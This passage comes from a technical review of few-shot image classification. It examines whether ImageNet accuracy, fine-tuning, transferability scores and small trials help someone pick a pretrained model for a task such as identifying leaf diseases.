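A model with δ = 4 and *D* = 30 separates the classes more widely than one with δ = 3 and *D* = 5, but has more irrelevant variation. With one image per class, the first model would get about 77% right and the second 80%. With five, the first would get 93% and the second 90%. A five-shot benchmark can therefore mislead someone who has one image per class.

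*The Geometry of Saturation* (2026), a study of frozen features on 49 few-shot tasks, offers similar evidence. It relates the point at which more labels stop helping to the features' effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which they vary. But it used only three sets of features, and nobody seems to have tested whether effective rank explains the cross-entropy model's lead at one shot.

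### What fine-tuning can recover

A classifier on frozen features can use only the information that reaches the last layer. Suppose an earlier layer computes two numbers for each leaf, one for its outline and one for the texture of its spots. If the last layer multiplies the texture number by zero, because separating ImageNet's classes didn't require it, two diseases with the same outline get identical features, and no classifier on top can separate them. Fine-tuning also adjusts the last layer's weights, and a small change from zero is enough to make the features differ. This is probably why fine-tuning removed most of the differences between training losses described earlier.

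If supervised training discards more detail in its last layers, supervised models should gain more from fine-tuning. In Luo's results, they do gain more than DINO. Compared with a nearest-centroid classifier, fine-tuning adds 7.8 points for the cross-entropy ViT-B and 6.8 for DINO at five shots, and 4.5 and 2.5 points respectively at one shot. With ResNet-50 at five shots, the cross-entropy model gains 6.0 points and DINO gains 4.9. However, MoCo-v2, which is also self-supervised, gains 8.9 points with the same ResNet-50. A model with poor frozen features may have more room to improve, however it was trained.

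Which layers need adjusting depends on the images. In *Strong Baselines for Parameter Efficient Few-Shot Fine-tuning*, Basu, Massiceti and colleagues (2023) adjusted only the layer-normalisation weights of vision transformers, which rescale and shift the values inside each layer. They adjusted the final layer and one other layer at a time. For datasets close to ImageNet, such as birds and flowers, a late layer worked better as the other layer. For traffic signs, doodles and handwritten characters, leaving the early layers unadjusted lowered accuracy by about 10 points, apparently because adjusting later layers can't fully compensate.

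### Learning rates and other details

Luo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was best or tied for best even with one labeled image per class. Researchers had long expected fine-tuning on a handful of images to overfit badly, and the first Meta-Dataset results seemed to confirm this. Luo and colleagues attribute those results to the original benchmark testing different adaptation methods on different pretrained networks, and to researchers usually searching for a single learning rate (the size of the training steps) for the whole network.

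A single learning rate works poorly because the output layer is new, while the other layers are already trained. A rate high enough to train the output layer quickly can ruin the pretrained features, which 25 images are too few to rebuild, but a lower rate that protects them may leave the output layer undertrained. When Luo and colleagues searched for the two rates separately, accuracy improved considerably, and the best rate for the pretrained layers was typically much lower than for the output layer. In the 2026 follow-up, they add that successful fine-tuning makes many tiny adjustments throughout the network, which change the deeper features without erasing what the model had learned.

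A pathologist who fine-tunes a model still has to choose the learning rates. In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) found that few-shot fine-tuning is fairly sensitive to the learning rate, and that the support set (the few labelled examples available for a task) is too small to select a good one. They chose it using five extra labelled tasks from the same domain. Luo's 2023 fine-tuning results also relied on separate validation data, so they may be better than someone with only 25 labelled images could achieve.

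Other details of fine-tuning can determine which kind of model performs better. Basu and colleagues compared DINO and DeiT models using two versions of full fine-tuning. Both compute centroids from the support images and train the network to assign images to the right centroid. One version trains on recoloured and shifted copies of the support images, and the other trains on the originals. Training on the originals is too easy because each image has already helped determine its own centroid.

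| Full fine-tuning on Meta-Dataset | DINO | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on altered copies | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Practice on the originals | 72.2 | 71.4 |

The supervised models are ahead in the first case and behind in the second. The differences are under a point, but the comparison of ViT-B models depends on differences of about the same size. Basu and colleagues also found that the ranking of ten parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods changed with the pretrained model, which contradicts the independence claim more directly than Luo's results do. Their tasks vary in size and usually contain far more than 25 images, which might explain part of the disagreement.

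*Exploring Efficient Few-shot Adaptation for Vision Transformers* (2023) also reports that the benefit of its adaptation method varied with how the model had been pretrained. Further training a DINO model on ImageNet's labels there improved few-shot accuracy on ImageNet, birds and MSCOCO but lowered it on the other datasets, especially traffic signs and flowers, a difference that an average over many datasets would not show.

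### Whether fine-tuning restores the ImageNet ranking

Fine-tuning may make ImageNet accuracy a better predictor for supervised models. Swin-B scores almost eight points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In Luo's experiment with 25 models, Swin-B's five-shot lead over ResNet-50 is 1.1 points with a nearest-centroid classifier and 3.2 with fine-tuning. Its one-shot lead is 1.6 points with the nearest-centroid classifier and 3.3 with fine-tuning. In the 2026 follow-up, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B were also both far ahead of ResNet-50 after fine-tuning.

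The drop in few-shot accuracy among the best supervised ImageNet models may partly be a problem with their frozen features. The evidence covers only a few models, and none of these experiments fine-tuned the full set of 35. The time required is a serious obstacle. Luo and colleagues report that a nearest-centroid classifier usually handles a task within a second, while fine-tuning takes from several minutes to several hours. At three minutes per task, fine-tuning all 67 models on 2,000 tasks from each of nine datasets would take almost seven years on one machine.

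### When more labels become available

Luo and colleagues also varied the number of labelled images for one small network trained on miniImageNet. For logistic regression and fine-tuning, the error kept falling with the number of images, following a power law. Nearest-centroid classification worked well with one or five images per class but improved more slowly after that. The advantage of fine-tuning over nearest centroids depended mostly on the total number of labelled images, so it was about the same for ten classes with five images each as for five classes with ten.

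In a small-data experiment by Kornblith and colleagues, logistic regression on frozen features matched or beat fine-tuning. They appear to have used one learning rate for the whole network, which may have held fine-tuning back. The result also depends on the dataset. Luo and colleagues found no significant advantage for fine-tuning on ImageNet-like tasks with one or five images per class, but a larger one on doodles. *A Complete Survey on Contemporary Methods, Emerging Paradigms and Hybrid Approaches* (2024) still found no clear consensus on whether to freeze or fine-tune.

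With more labels, the choice of pretrained weights can stop mattering. In Kornblith's experiment, an Inception v4 trained from scratch on Aircraft caught up with a fine-tuned one at 1,600 images, or 16 per class. Beyond that point, better ImageNet weights would help little on this dataset, although a better architecture might still help. On full-sized datasets, fine-tuning beat logistic regression in 179 of 192 combinations of network and dataset.

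The best model can also change within the few-shot range. In *Navigating Data Scarcity using Foundation Models*, Woerner and Baumgartner (2024) tested 16 pretrained models on 19 medical datasets with between one and 30 labelled images per class. With up to five images per class, a linear classifier on the features of BiomedCLIP, a model trained on captioned images from medical papers, performed best on average. From seven images per class, a much larger general-purpose CLIP model was slightly better on average, although it was rarely the best on individual datasets. With 20 or more, even a fine-tuned ResNet-18 outperformed BiomedCLIP.

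In one of Woerner and Baumgartner's comparisons, a fine-tuned ResNet-18 clearly beat a fine-tuned ResNet-50, although standard versions of these networks score about 69% and 75% on ImageNet. They suggest that a simpler network may be preferable when there are few labels. If so, fine-tuning won't always favour the supervised model with the higher ImageNet score, at least on medical images. However, they didn't test ImageNet accuracy as a predictor.

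## Whether the pattern holds for larger models, and what predicts better

The models at the centre of the dispute learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Models pretrained on at least a hundred times as many images are now also available to download. These include CLIP, which learned from web images and their captions, and DINO's successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images alone.

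### Pretraining on far more images

In their 2026 follow-up, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the six ImageNet models described earlier and four models pretrained on more data. One of the four, BiT-R101, learned from the labels of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images. The table gives few-shot accuracy averaged over all ten datasets, then on four of them. The first row shows the highest score among the six ImageNet models in each column, so its scores come from several models.

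| Model | Pretraining images | Average | Aircraft | Fungi | Plant diseases | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ImageNet model | 1.28 million | 78.0 | 57.7 | 62.9 | 86.3 | 89.1 |
| BiT-R101 | 14 million | 79.5 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 91.1 | 87.0 |
| CLIP-base | 400 million | 82.7 | 78.8 | 54.8 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| DINOv2-small | 142 million | 82.8 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 89.8 | 87.0 |
| DINOv2-base | 142 million | 85.3 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 91.8 | 87.7 |

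All four models trained on extra images did better on average than any ImageNet model. They also differ in architecture and training method, so the extra images may not be the only cause. The extra data didn't help on EuroSAT's satellite images.

CLIP would be a poor choice for the pathologist. Its average is 4.7 points above the best ImageNet model's, but on plant diseases it did worse than five of the six. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the class names. CLIP compares an image with the text of each class name, and the names of fungi and plant diseases are mostly rare words. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned only the half of CLIP that processes images, accuracy on plant diseases rose to 83.7%.

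*DINOv3* (2025) makes it easier to check whether ImageNet accuracy still predicts performance among such models. It compares nine large models by training linear classifiers on their frozen features, but it uses full training sets, so the results aren't few-shot. The last column shows results for a task closer to one-shot, in which the artworks in a museum's collection are ranked by how similar their features are to those of a query photograph, with no further training. The bottom row gives each column's rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy, calculated from the published scores.

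| Model | Text in pretraining | ImageNet | 12 smaller datasets | Places (scenes) | iNat21 (species) | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE | yes | 89.3 | 94.5 | 71.3 | 87.0 | 10.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | yes | 89.1 | 93.7 | 70.5 | 82.7 | 13.9 |
| DINOv3 | no | 88.4 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 89.8 | 55.4 |
| AM-RADIO | copies other models' features | 88.0 | 93.9 | 70.2 | 83.7 | 30.5 |
| AIMv2 | yes | 87.9 | 92.9 | 70.7 | 83.2 | 29.5 |
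| EVA-CLIP | yes | 87.9 | 92.9 | 71.1 | 83.5 | 0.5 |
| DINOv2 | no | 87.3 | 92.6 | 68.2 | 86.1 | 44.6 |
| Web-DINO | no | 85.9 | 90.2 | 69.6 | 74.1 | 35.2 |
| Franca | no | 84.8 | 87.7 | 64.6 | 70.6 | 27.2 |
| **Rank correlation** | | | **0.95** | **0.71** | **0.61** | **−0.25** |

On the twelve smaller datasets, which cover scenes, objects and textures, the models rank almost exactly as they do on ImageNet. On iNat21's plant and animal species, the relation is looser and depends on the two weakest models, Web-DINO and Franca. Without them, the rank correlation drops to 0.16 on iNat21 but is still 0.89 on the smaller datasets. For artworks there is no positive relation, and for Oxford landmarks, tested the same way, the correlation is only 0.28.

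The four models trained on images alone rank in the same order on iNat21 as on ImageNet, and the four trained with text don't. That looks a little like the 2023 finding about self-supervised models, but four models would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24.

Training on text seems to help with some subjects more than others. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that its model beat OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, by 9.7 points on iNat21, a species dataset, but trailed it by 4.7 points on Cars and 5.3 on a scene dataset. Perhaps people who post photographs name the make of a car more often than the species of a plant.

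ImageNet scores are also getting too close together to distinguish the best models. DINOv3 is 0.7 to 0.9 points behind SigLIP 2 and PE on the standard validation set, but all three score 90.4% or 90.5% with cleaner ImageNet labels. A gap of less than a point may therefore not reflect a real difference in accuracy, even on ImageNet's own classes.

### Downstream accuracy can level off

*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021), which predates DINOv2, examined how scale affects supervised models. It used over 4,800 training runs that other researchers had mostly done for other purposes. The runs included 2,974 vision transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers (networks that use neither convolution nor attention) and 249 ResNets, with between ten million and ten billion weights. The models learned from the labels of ImageNet-21K or of JFT, Google's private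 collection of 303 million images in 18,000 classes.

The team compared two scores for each model. Upstream accuracy is accuracy on the pretraining task, here JFT or ImageNet-21K rather than the usual ImageNet benchmark. Downstream accuracy is accuracy on a new dataset, which they mostly measured by training a linear classifier on frozen features with 1 to 25 labelled images per class.

As upstream accuracy rose, downstream accuracy usually levelled off well below 100%. They described this with the curve

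$$e_{\text{down}} = k\,(e_{\text{up}})^{\alpha} + e_{\text{IR}}$$

where the *e*'s are error rates and *k* and α are constants fitted for each new dataset. The last term, the irreducible error, is what would remain if the model made no upstream errors at all. Take *k* = 1, α = 2 and an irreducible error of 10%, values chosen only to show the shape. Cutting the upstream error from 60% to 40% then lowers the downstream error from 46% to 26%. Cutting it from 20% to zero lowers the downstream error only from 14% to 10%.

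Ambiguous or mislabelled test images can't account for all of the irreducible error, because it shrank with more labelled images per class and changed with the pretraining dataset, even though the test images stayed the same.

Abnar and colleagues fitted the curve to the upper edge of the plot, which is the best downstream accuracy available at each upstream accuracy. The edge includes the straight lines between neighbouring top models, because picking one of the two models at random for each image gives an accuracy on that line. Fitting the edge predicted the results of more accurate models about ten times better than fitting all the points. But a curve of this form can only rise or flatten, so it can't represent the fall that the 2023 comparison found among the best supervised models, even though Abnar's plots contain many individual models with higher upstream and lower downstream accuracy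 than others.

Making the model larger, adding pretraining images and training for longer all moved models along the same curve. Given the upstream accuracy, these three quantities added almost nothing to the prediction. Other training settings moved models off the curve. For example, stronger weight decay on the output layer could lower upstream accuracy while raising accuracy on some new datasets, and the best setting differed between datasets. The team thinks the stronger decay moves information from the output layer into the layers below. That would fit the earlier evidence that training recipes can break the relation.

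Comparing layers also suggests why performance on some datasets levels off early. For images of bowel tissue under a microscope, features from the fifth or sixth layer worked better than those from the end of the network. Further pretraining presumably improved the late layers most, and those layers were of little use for this dataset.

Kornblith and colleagues found a straight line on the logit scale, but Abnar's team found a bend on that scale too. Abnar's team suspects the earlier study covered too narrow a range of accuracies for the bend to show.

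Because ImageNet was one of the new datasets, the study can also be used to check whether few-shot accuracy on ImageNet predicts few-shot accuracy on other datasets. The models that did best on ImageNet came close to the best on several other datasets, but not all. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) used five-shot ImageNet accuracy as a proxy for general transfer quality.

### What the pretraining images show

Abnar's two pretraining datasets differ in both size and content. In *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of the two. They pretrained ResNet-50s with CLIP's method on collections from sources such as Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo company Shutterstock, using similar numbers of images in most comparisons. They then fine-tuned each network on nine datasets, with 1, 5, 10 or 20 labelled images per class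 or with the full training set.

The choice of collection made a clear difference with few labels but a much smaller one with many. With full training sets, accuracy averaged 79.5% with the worst collection for each dataset and 82.4% with the best, compared with 65.7% for training from scratch. These figures may be slightly too high because the team picked the fine-tuning settings that did best on the test images.

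The best collection for each dataset depended on subject matter. Reddit images, which include many cats and dogs, gave the best results on Pets. Shutterstock, whose captions often contain words like "pattern" and "texture", did best on Textures. The Wikipedia images, which mostly show places and buildings, usually gave the worst results. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports a similar pattern. Training on Flickr images worked better for birds and flowers, and training on OpenAI's own web collection worked better for cars and pets, but the averages were about equal.

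Entezari and colleagues also tested how many captioned web images a model needs to match one trained on ImageNet's labelled images. Fifteen times as many were enough for CIFAR-100. Matching ImageNet on textures and two sets of everyday objects took about 2,000 times as many. On Pets, the web model was still far behind with that much data, probably because ImageNet has so many dog breeds. The model with 2,000 times the data also had a different architecture, so that figure is a rough estimate.

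With five labelled photographs per class, accuracy depends heavily on whether the pretraining images included anything like the new classes. An ImageNet score gives little information about that, because a model pretrained on a million images of leaves and one pretrained on a million images of buildings could have the same score.

### Choosing a model for medical scans

Models for three-dimensional medical scans have no ImageNet accuracy, so developers compare them on medical tasks. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 pretrained models and two that started from random weights, all fine-tuned on the same 14 tasks. Nine tasks were to outline a structure, such as a tumour or an artery, and five were to predict a diagnosis or a number, such as the patient's age, from the whole scan.

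Rankings varied a great deal across the 14 tasks. No model ranked in the top three on every task, though that is a demanding standard. Seven different models came first on the nine outlining tasks, and none reached the top three on more than four. One model ranked first at outlining multiple sclerosis lesions but 21st at outlining brain arteries, although both tasks use images of the head. A network with random initial weights came second at estimating brain age, ahead of every version of the same architecture pretrained on the benchmark's full main dataset.

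Some general advice would still have helped in choosing a model. In pairs of models pretrained on the same scans with the same objective, the convolutional network beat the vision transformer in 57 of 70 comparisons. The model DINO3D ranked in the top three on seven of the 14 tasks, but 14th at predicting survival. These tasks had far more labels than a few-shot task, so the rankings might differ with five scans per class.

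*Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that transfer depends on how well the pretraining objective matches the new task. It compares two models trained on prostate scans across five tasks. One learned to fill in hidden parts of scans, and the other learned by a contrastive method. If the proposal is right, the first should be better suited to repairing or sharpening images, and the second to classifying them and outlining lesions.

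The match was measured by how far a model's features moved during fine-tuning, since a small movement means the pretrained features already suited the task. The less the features moved, the more the fine-tuned model improved on a network designed for that task, with a correlation stronger than −0.8 for both models.

The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. It comes from two models and five tasks, and the reported numbers seem inconsistent. The text gives the same gains, 21.23% and 8.99%, for the first model's worst-matched tasks and the second model's best-matched ones. It also describes the first model's pretrained layers as frozen during fine-tuning, which would mean their features couldn't have moved. Calculating the movement also requires fine-tuning the model, so the measure could explain a result but couldn't help anyone avoid fine-tuning.

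### Scores calculated from the new images

A transferability estimator is a formula that scores each pretrained model on the labelled images of the new task, without fine-tuning it. LEEP is one of the simplest. It uses the model's original output layer, which still produces a probability for every ImageNet class when it receives a picture of a leaf. Write θ_z(*x*ᵢ) for the probability of ImageNet class *z* on image *x*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ for that image's new label. With *n* labelled images,

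$$\mathrm{LEEP}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{z}\hat P(y_i\mid z)\,\theta_z(x_i)$$

Here P̂(*y* | *z*) is the share of class *z*'s total probability that falls on images with the new label *y*. The formula measures how well the ImageNet classes predict the new ones.

Suppose a task has two leaf diseases, blight and rust, with equally many images, and the output layer uses only two ImageNet classes, "cabbage" and "mushroom". Model A gives every blighted leaf a "cabbage" probability of 0.9 and every rusted leaf 0.1. Blighted leaves therefore receive 90% of the total "cabbage" probability, so the estimated probability of the correct disease is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the score is log 0.82 = −0.20. Model B gives 0.6 and 0.4, so its estimated probability of the correct disease is 0.52 and its score is −0.65, barely above the −0.69 from giving each disease a probability of 0.5.

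LEEP needs an output layer, so it can't score a self-supervised model without a substitute for that layer. It can also be badly misleading when there are few labels. If a model placed each of the pathologist's 25 photographs in a different ImageNet class with complete certainty, each of those classes would correspond to exactly one photograph. The model would then score 0, the highest possible, even if it were useless for classifying new leaves.

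LogME instead uses the features to calculate how probable the new labels are under a linear model, averaged over all the weights the linear model might have. A pretrained model gets a low score if its features fit the labels only with a few carefully chosen weights, which gives some protection against this kind of overfitting.

Researchers usually test these estimators by checking whether they rank models in the order of their fine-tuned accuracy. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined the most common test, which uses 11 convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. They measured agreement with a weighted Kendall correlation, which compares the two rankings pair by pair and gives more weight to pairs that include a top model. Averaged over six datasets, LogME scored 0.57, the best of six estimators. A fixed ranking with ResNet-152 first, the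 same for every dataset, scored 0.91.

The fixed list works because ResNet-152 is the best of the 11 models on eight of the benchmark's ten datasets. Singh and colleagues ordered the list by model size, alternating between two families, and may have drawn on knowledge of which models tend to do best. Even so, an estimator that adapts to the dataset should do at least as well as a fixed list. When they removed the larger versions of each family, the estimators' scores mostly dropped below 0.6. The difference between two models' LogME scores also didn't show how far apart their accuracies were. On Pets, a difference of 0.09 could go with an accuracy gap of 0.5 points or 2.5.

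A ranking by ImageNet accuracy is also a fixed list, so the critique gives it some indirect support, at least for older supervised networks under full fine-tuning. Kornblith and colleagues found their near-perfect correlation in a similar setting.

Tang and colleagues made a fairer comparison on four outlining tasks, using a fixed list that ordered models only by their ranks on other tasks. The list's ordinary Kendall correlation with the fine-tuned ranking was 0.49, compared with −0.11 for LogME and 0.43 for the team's own estimator, InsightRank. But InsightRank was better at identifying the top models. The best of its three highest-ranked models was on average 0.16 points below the best of all 23, compared with 1.13 points for the fixed list. On the five whole-scan tasks, which the team had used to develop InsightRank, its top three never included the best model.

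An estimator designed for one purpose can do much better than the usual scores. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to predict which of 70 vision models would work best as the image-processing part of a chatbot. Scores from linear classifiers and nearest neighbours, the usual measures, had rank correlations of only 0.48 to 0.60 with the finished systems' performance, while the paper's own method, RAVEL, reached 0.82 to 0.90. RAVEL checks whether images that the vision model places close together have captions that the language model also places close together.

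Much of that improvement came from rescaling the features so that a few dominant directions no longer determined which images counted as close. An earlier version of the method, without the rescaling, worked well on a moderately sized set of models but got much worse as the team added more varied ones.

### How noisy a small trial is

The pathologist could test the models directly instead of using the formulas. With a nearest-centroid classifier, this takes seconds. The pathologist leaves out one photograph, calculates the centroids from the other 24, classifies the one left out, and repeats this for all 25. This measures few-shot accuracy on the pathologist's own photographs, and it works for both supervised and self-supervised models.

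Its weakness is noise. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, a score based on 25 photographs has a standard error of about 8 points. Comparing two models on the same photographs doesn't help much. If exactly one of the two is right on a fifth of the images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{25}}\approx 0.09$$

or 9 points. Detecting a true difference of 3 points with reasonable confidence would take about 900 labelled photographs. Trying more models makes the winner's score misleading as well. Among ten models that all have a true accuracy of 80%, the best would score about 91% on average if their errors were independent.

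Fine-tuning adds further uncertainty. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2-small on EuroSAT with one labelled image per class and found that accuracy on individual tasks ranged from under 50% to over 80%, depending on which images they drew. Across ten such tasks, the best learning rate for the pretrained layers also varied by a factor of 25. Choosing settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the support set as a test, gave worse results than using the dataset's average best settings. Cross-validation is also impossible with only one image per class.

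The 2026 benchmark avoids choosing one setting by averaging predictions over many. On EuroSAT, nine settings scored between 42.5% and 71.0%, and the average of their predictions scored 70.2%. Averaging makes a fine-tuning trial more stable, but it can't make up for having so few photographs to test on.

A trial with 25 photographs can still detect large differences between models. In the 2026 benchmark, DINOv2-base beat CLIP by 14.6 points on plant diseases. By the calculation above, the trial would rank two models that far apart correctly more than nine times in ten. DINOv2-base beat BiT-R101 by 0.7 points, and the trial would rank two models that close correctly only slightly more than half the time.

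## When benchmark rankings carry over to new data

A trial on 25 photographs can't separate models that are close in accuracy, so the pathologist still has to rely partly on rankings other people measured on other images. Anyone who picks a model from a benchmark is in a similar position, whether they have five labelled images per class or five thousand. Every model's score may change on new images, but the model that is better on ImageNet may still be better, which is all they need to know to choose one.

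### New photographs of the same classes

The mildest test is to collect new photographs and keep everything else the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set of 10,000 images, ten per class. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, searching Flickr for pictures from a similar period and having at least ten crowd workers judge whether each one showed its class. They then tested existing models on both sets, using the models' original output layers.

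Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. A ResNet-152 went from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Yet both kept their exact places in the ranking, 21st and 64th. At the top, PNASNet dropped from first to third and NASNet-A Large rose from fourth to first, but these two had been only 0.4 points apart and both scored 72.2% on the new images. A straight line fits the results well:

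$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11\times\text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

A model with 70% on the old images should therefore get about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% about 68.6%.

Each point gained on the old validation images came with 1.11 points on the new ones (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19). This slope is evidence against one kind of overfitting, in which developers gradually select models that happen to suit the old images, because later models would then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues note that overfitting could still have lowered every model's new score equally. Luo and colleagues suspect that the features of newer models suit ImageNet's thousand classes too closely, which the new images can't test because they show the same classes.

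The scores seem to have fallen mostly because the new images were harder. Recht's team also assembled a version from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, using the ten per class that the most workers had accepted. On that version, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original set instead of 11.8 points lower. The choice of images moved scores by 14 points, about as much as the range among convolutional networks after AlexNet. The relation between old and new accuracy was still nearly linear.

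In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that part of the extra difficulty came from statistical bias in how the new images were chosen. Recht's team had tried to match old and new images by the share of workers who accepted them, but ten workers give only a rough estimate of that share. Typical Flickr search results are poorer examples of their class than ImageNet's pictures, so when nine out of ten workers accept a Flickr picture, that share is more likely to be an overestimate. When Engstrom's team showed each image to 40 workers, the workers accepted the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After the team corrected for this bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. An absolute score can therefore depend on how many people checked the labels.

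Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order survives. Suppose the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each network has a skill *s*. In their model, a network's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below a value. Take σ = 1 and two networks with skills of 1 and 1.5. On a test set with a mean difficulty of 0, they get 76% and 86% right. On a harder set with a mean of 0.5, they get 64% and 76%. The formula always increases with *s*, so the order can't change however hard the images are.

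The team presents this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The illustration works because each network in it has only one skill. If telling leaf diseases apart takes a second skill that ImageNet doesn't measure, a network could be ahead in one skill and behind in the other.

### Whether small leads survive

Recht's models ranged from 21% to 83% on the old images, and a ranking is easy to preserve when models are that far apart. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* covers a harder case. It compares twelve self-supervised ResNet-50s, seven of which lie within 2.3 points of each other on ImageNet. Each has a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, and the study applied these classifiers to five variants of ImageNet without any further training:

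- ReaL keeps the validation images but gives them more careful labels, sometimes several per image.
- v2 is Recht's new test set.
- Adversarial, also called ImageNet-A, contains photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified.
- Sketch contains drawings without colour or texture.
- Rendition shows 200 of the classes in other styles.

The table gives the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on each variant, calculated from the published rankings.

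| Variant | All 12 models | Top 7 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| v2 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Sketch | 0.62 | −0.32 |
| Rendition | 0.60 | −0.36 |

Small leads on ImageNet held up fairly well with new labels and new photographs. On v2, the main changes in rank were among four models within 0.2 points of each other, which is 20 photographs, so they mean little. Small leads held up less well on drawings. DINO leads MoCo by 0.7 points on ImageNet but trails it by 6.9 on Sketch, which has over 50,000 images, so chance can't explain the reversal. The negative correlations across seven models are much less certain, and they come largely from DINO and SwAV, the top two on ImageNet. The Adversarial results also mean little, because every model scores between 1.1% and 3.3%.

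The study recommends testing on all the variants and combining the scores, but which model ranks first then depends on the formula. MoCo ranks first when the average is weighted by the number of images. OBoW, which is seventh on ImageNet, ranks first by geometric mean, mainly because of its 3.3% on the Adversarial set.

### New classes with every network retrained

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, changed the classes as well. They wanted to know whether researchers would have favoured the same architectures if they had spent the 2010s competing on a different dataset. They chose 1,000 nouns that aren't ImageNet classes. For each noun, they took 1,000 images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web images, based on how closely the captions matched the noun's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the images, so the labels are much less reliable than ImageNet's.

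They then trained six architectures on the new dataset from random weights: AlexNet, VGG-19, DenseNet-161, ResNet-152, ConvNeXt-L and EfficientNetV2-L. The best reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet. But all six ranked in the same order on both datasets, which would happen by chance one time in 720. The sizes of the gains also corresponded, and a straight line relating accuracy on the two datasets accounts for 98% of the variation.

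Salaudeen and Hardt knew the expected order, so they could have kept tuning a network until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they fixed the rules in advance. Every network had the same budget and the same options for learning rate, schedule and weight decay, and they widened the options only if a network failed to train. They avoided extensive use of techniques such as label smoothing and stronger augmentation, so some networks may have performed below their best. The common procedure also removed most of the differences in training recipe that complicate comparisons of downloaded models.

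However, the six architectures span a decade of progress, and most are far apart in accuracy. When the team trained the same networks on CIFAR-10, the top two swapped places, but their margins of error overlapped.

ConvNeXt-L ranked second on the new dataset but second from last among supervised models on few-shot tasks in Luo's comparison. These results are compatible because Salaudeen and Hardt ranked architectures, while Luo and colleagues ranked trained models. On the new dataset, each network learned new features from about a million images of the new classes, so any gaps in its ImageNet features didn't matter. In Luo's comparison, the features came from ImageNet alone. If ConvNeXt-L's ImageNet features don't distinguish two leaf diseases, a nearest-centroid classifier can't recover the difference, even if the same architecture would learn it easily from thousands of leaf images.

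The pathologist has too few photographs to retrain anything and has to choose a set of weights. A ranking of retrained architectures is weak evidence for that choice. Salaudeen and Hardt also ran a test slightly closer to the pathologist's case, in which they kept the pretrained features and retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-10. Networks with higher accuracy on the pretraining dataset still tended to do better, but CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, far more than the pathologist has.

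### Images collected for a practical purpose

The new dataset's classes differ from ImageNet's, but its pictures also come from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) point out in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* that the images in all 12 datasets in Kornblith's study come from the web too. They instead chose six datasets whose makers had collected the images for a practical purpose. One dataset, which is close to the pathologist's problem, contains photographs of cassava leaves that are healthy or have one of four diseases.

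They downloaded 19 ImageNet models, with output-layer accuracies from 56.5% to 83.4%, and fine-tuned each on six datasets after a wide search for good settings. Three datasets are scored by accuracy, and the other three by measures that suit their labels better. The table gives the rank correlation of each dataset's scores with ImageNet accuracy and with average performance on the other five datasets. The last column gives Pearson's *r* with ImageNet accuracy for the 14 models above 70%.

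| Dataset | Training images | ImageNet, 19 models | Other five datasets, 19 models | ImageNet, 14 best (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 14,071 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Proteins under a microscope | 22,582 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Melanoma | 46,372 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 17,118 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
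| EuroSAT | 21,600 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

ImageNet accuracy helps identify the weakest models, but it predicts little among the 14 that someone might use. On cassava leaves, the best of the 19 models is VGG-13, a 2014 design that scores 71.6% on ImageNet. With only 14 models, the correlations are uncertain, and a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.6. In the published scores, a model with ten more points on ImageNet scores about 0.2 points higher on cassava leaves on average, with a rough 95% interval from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 1.5.

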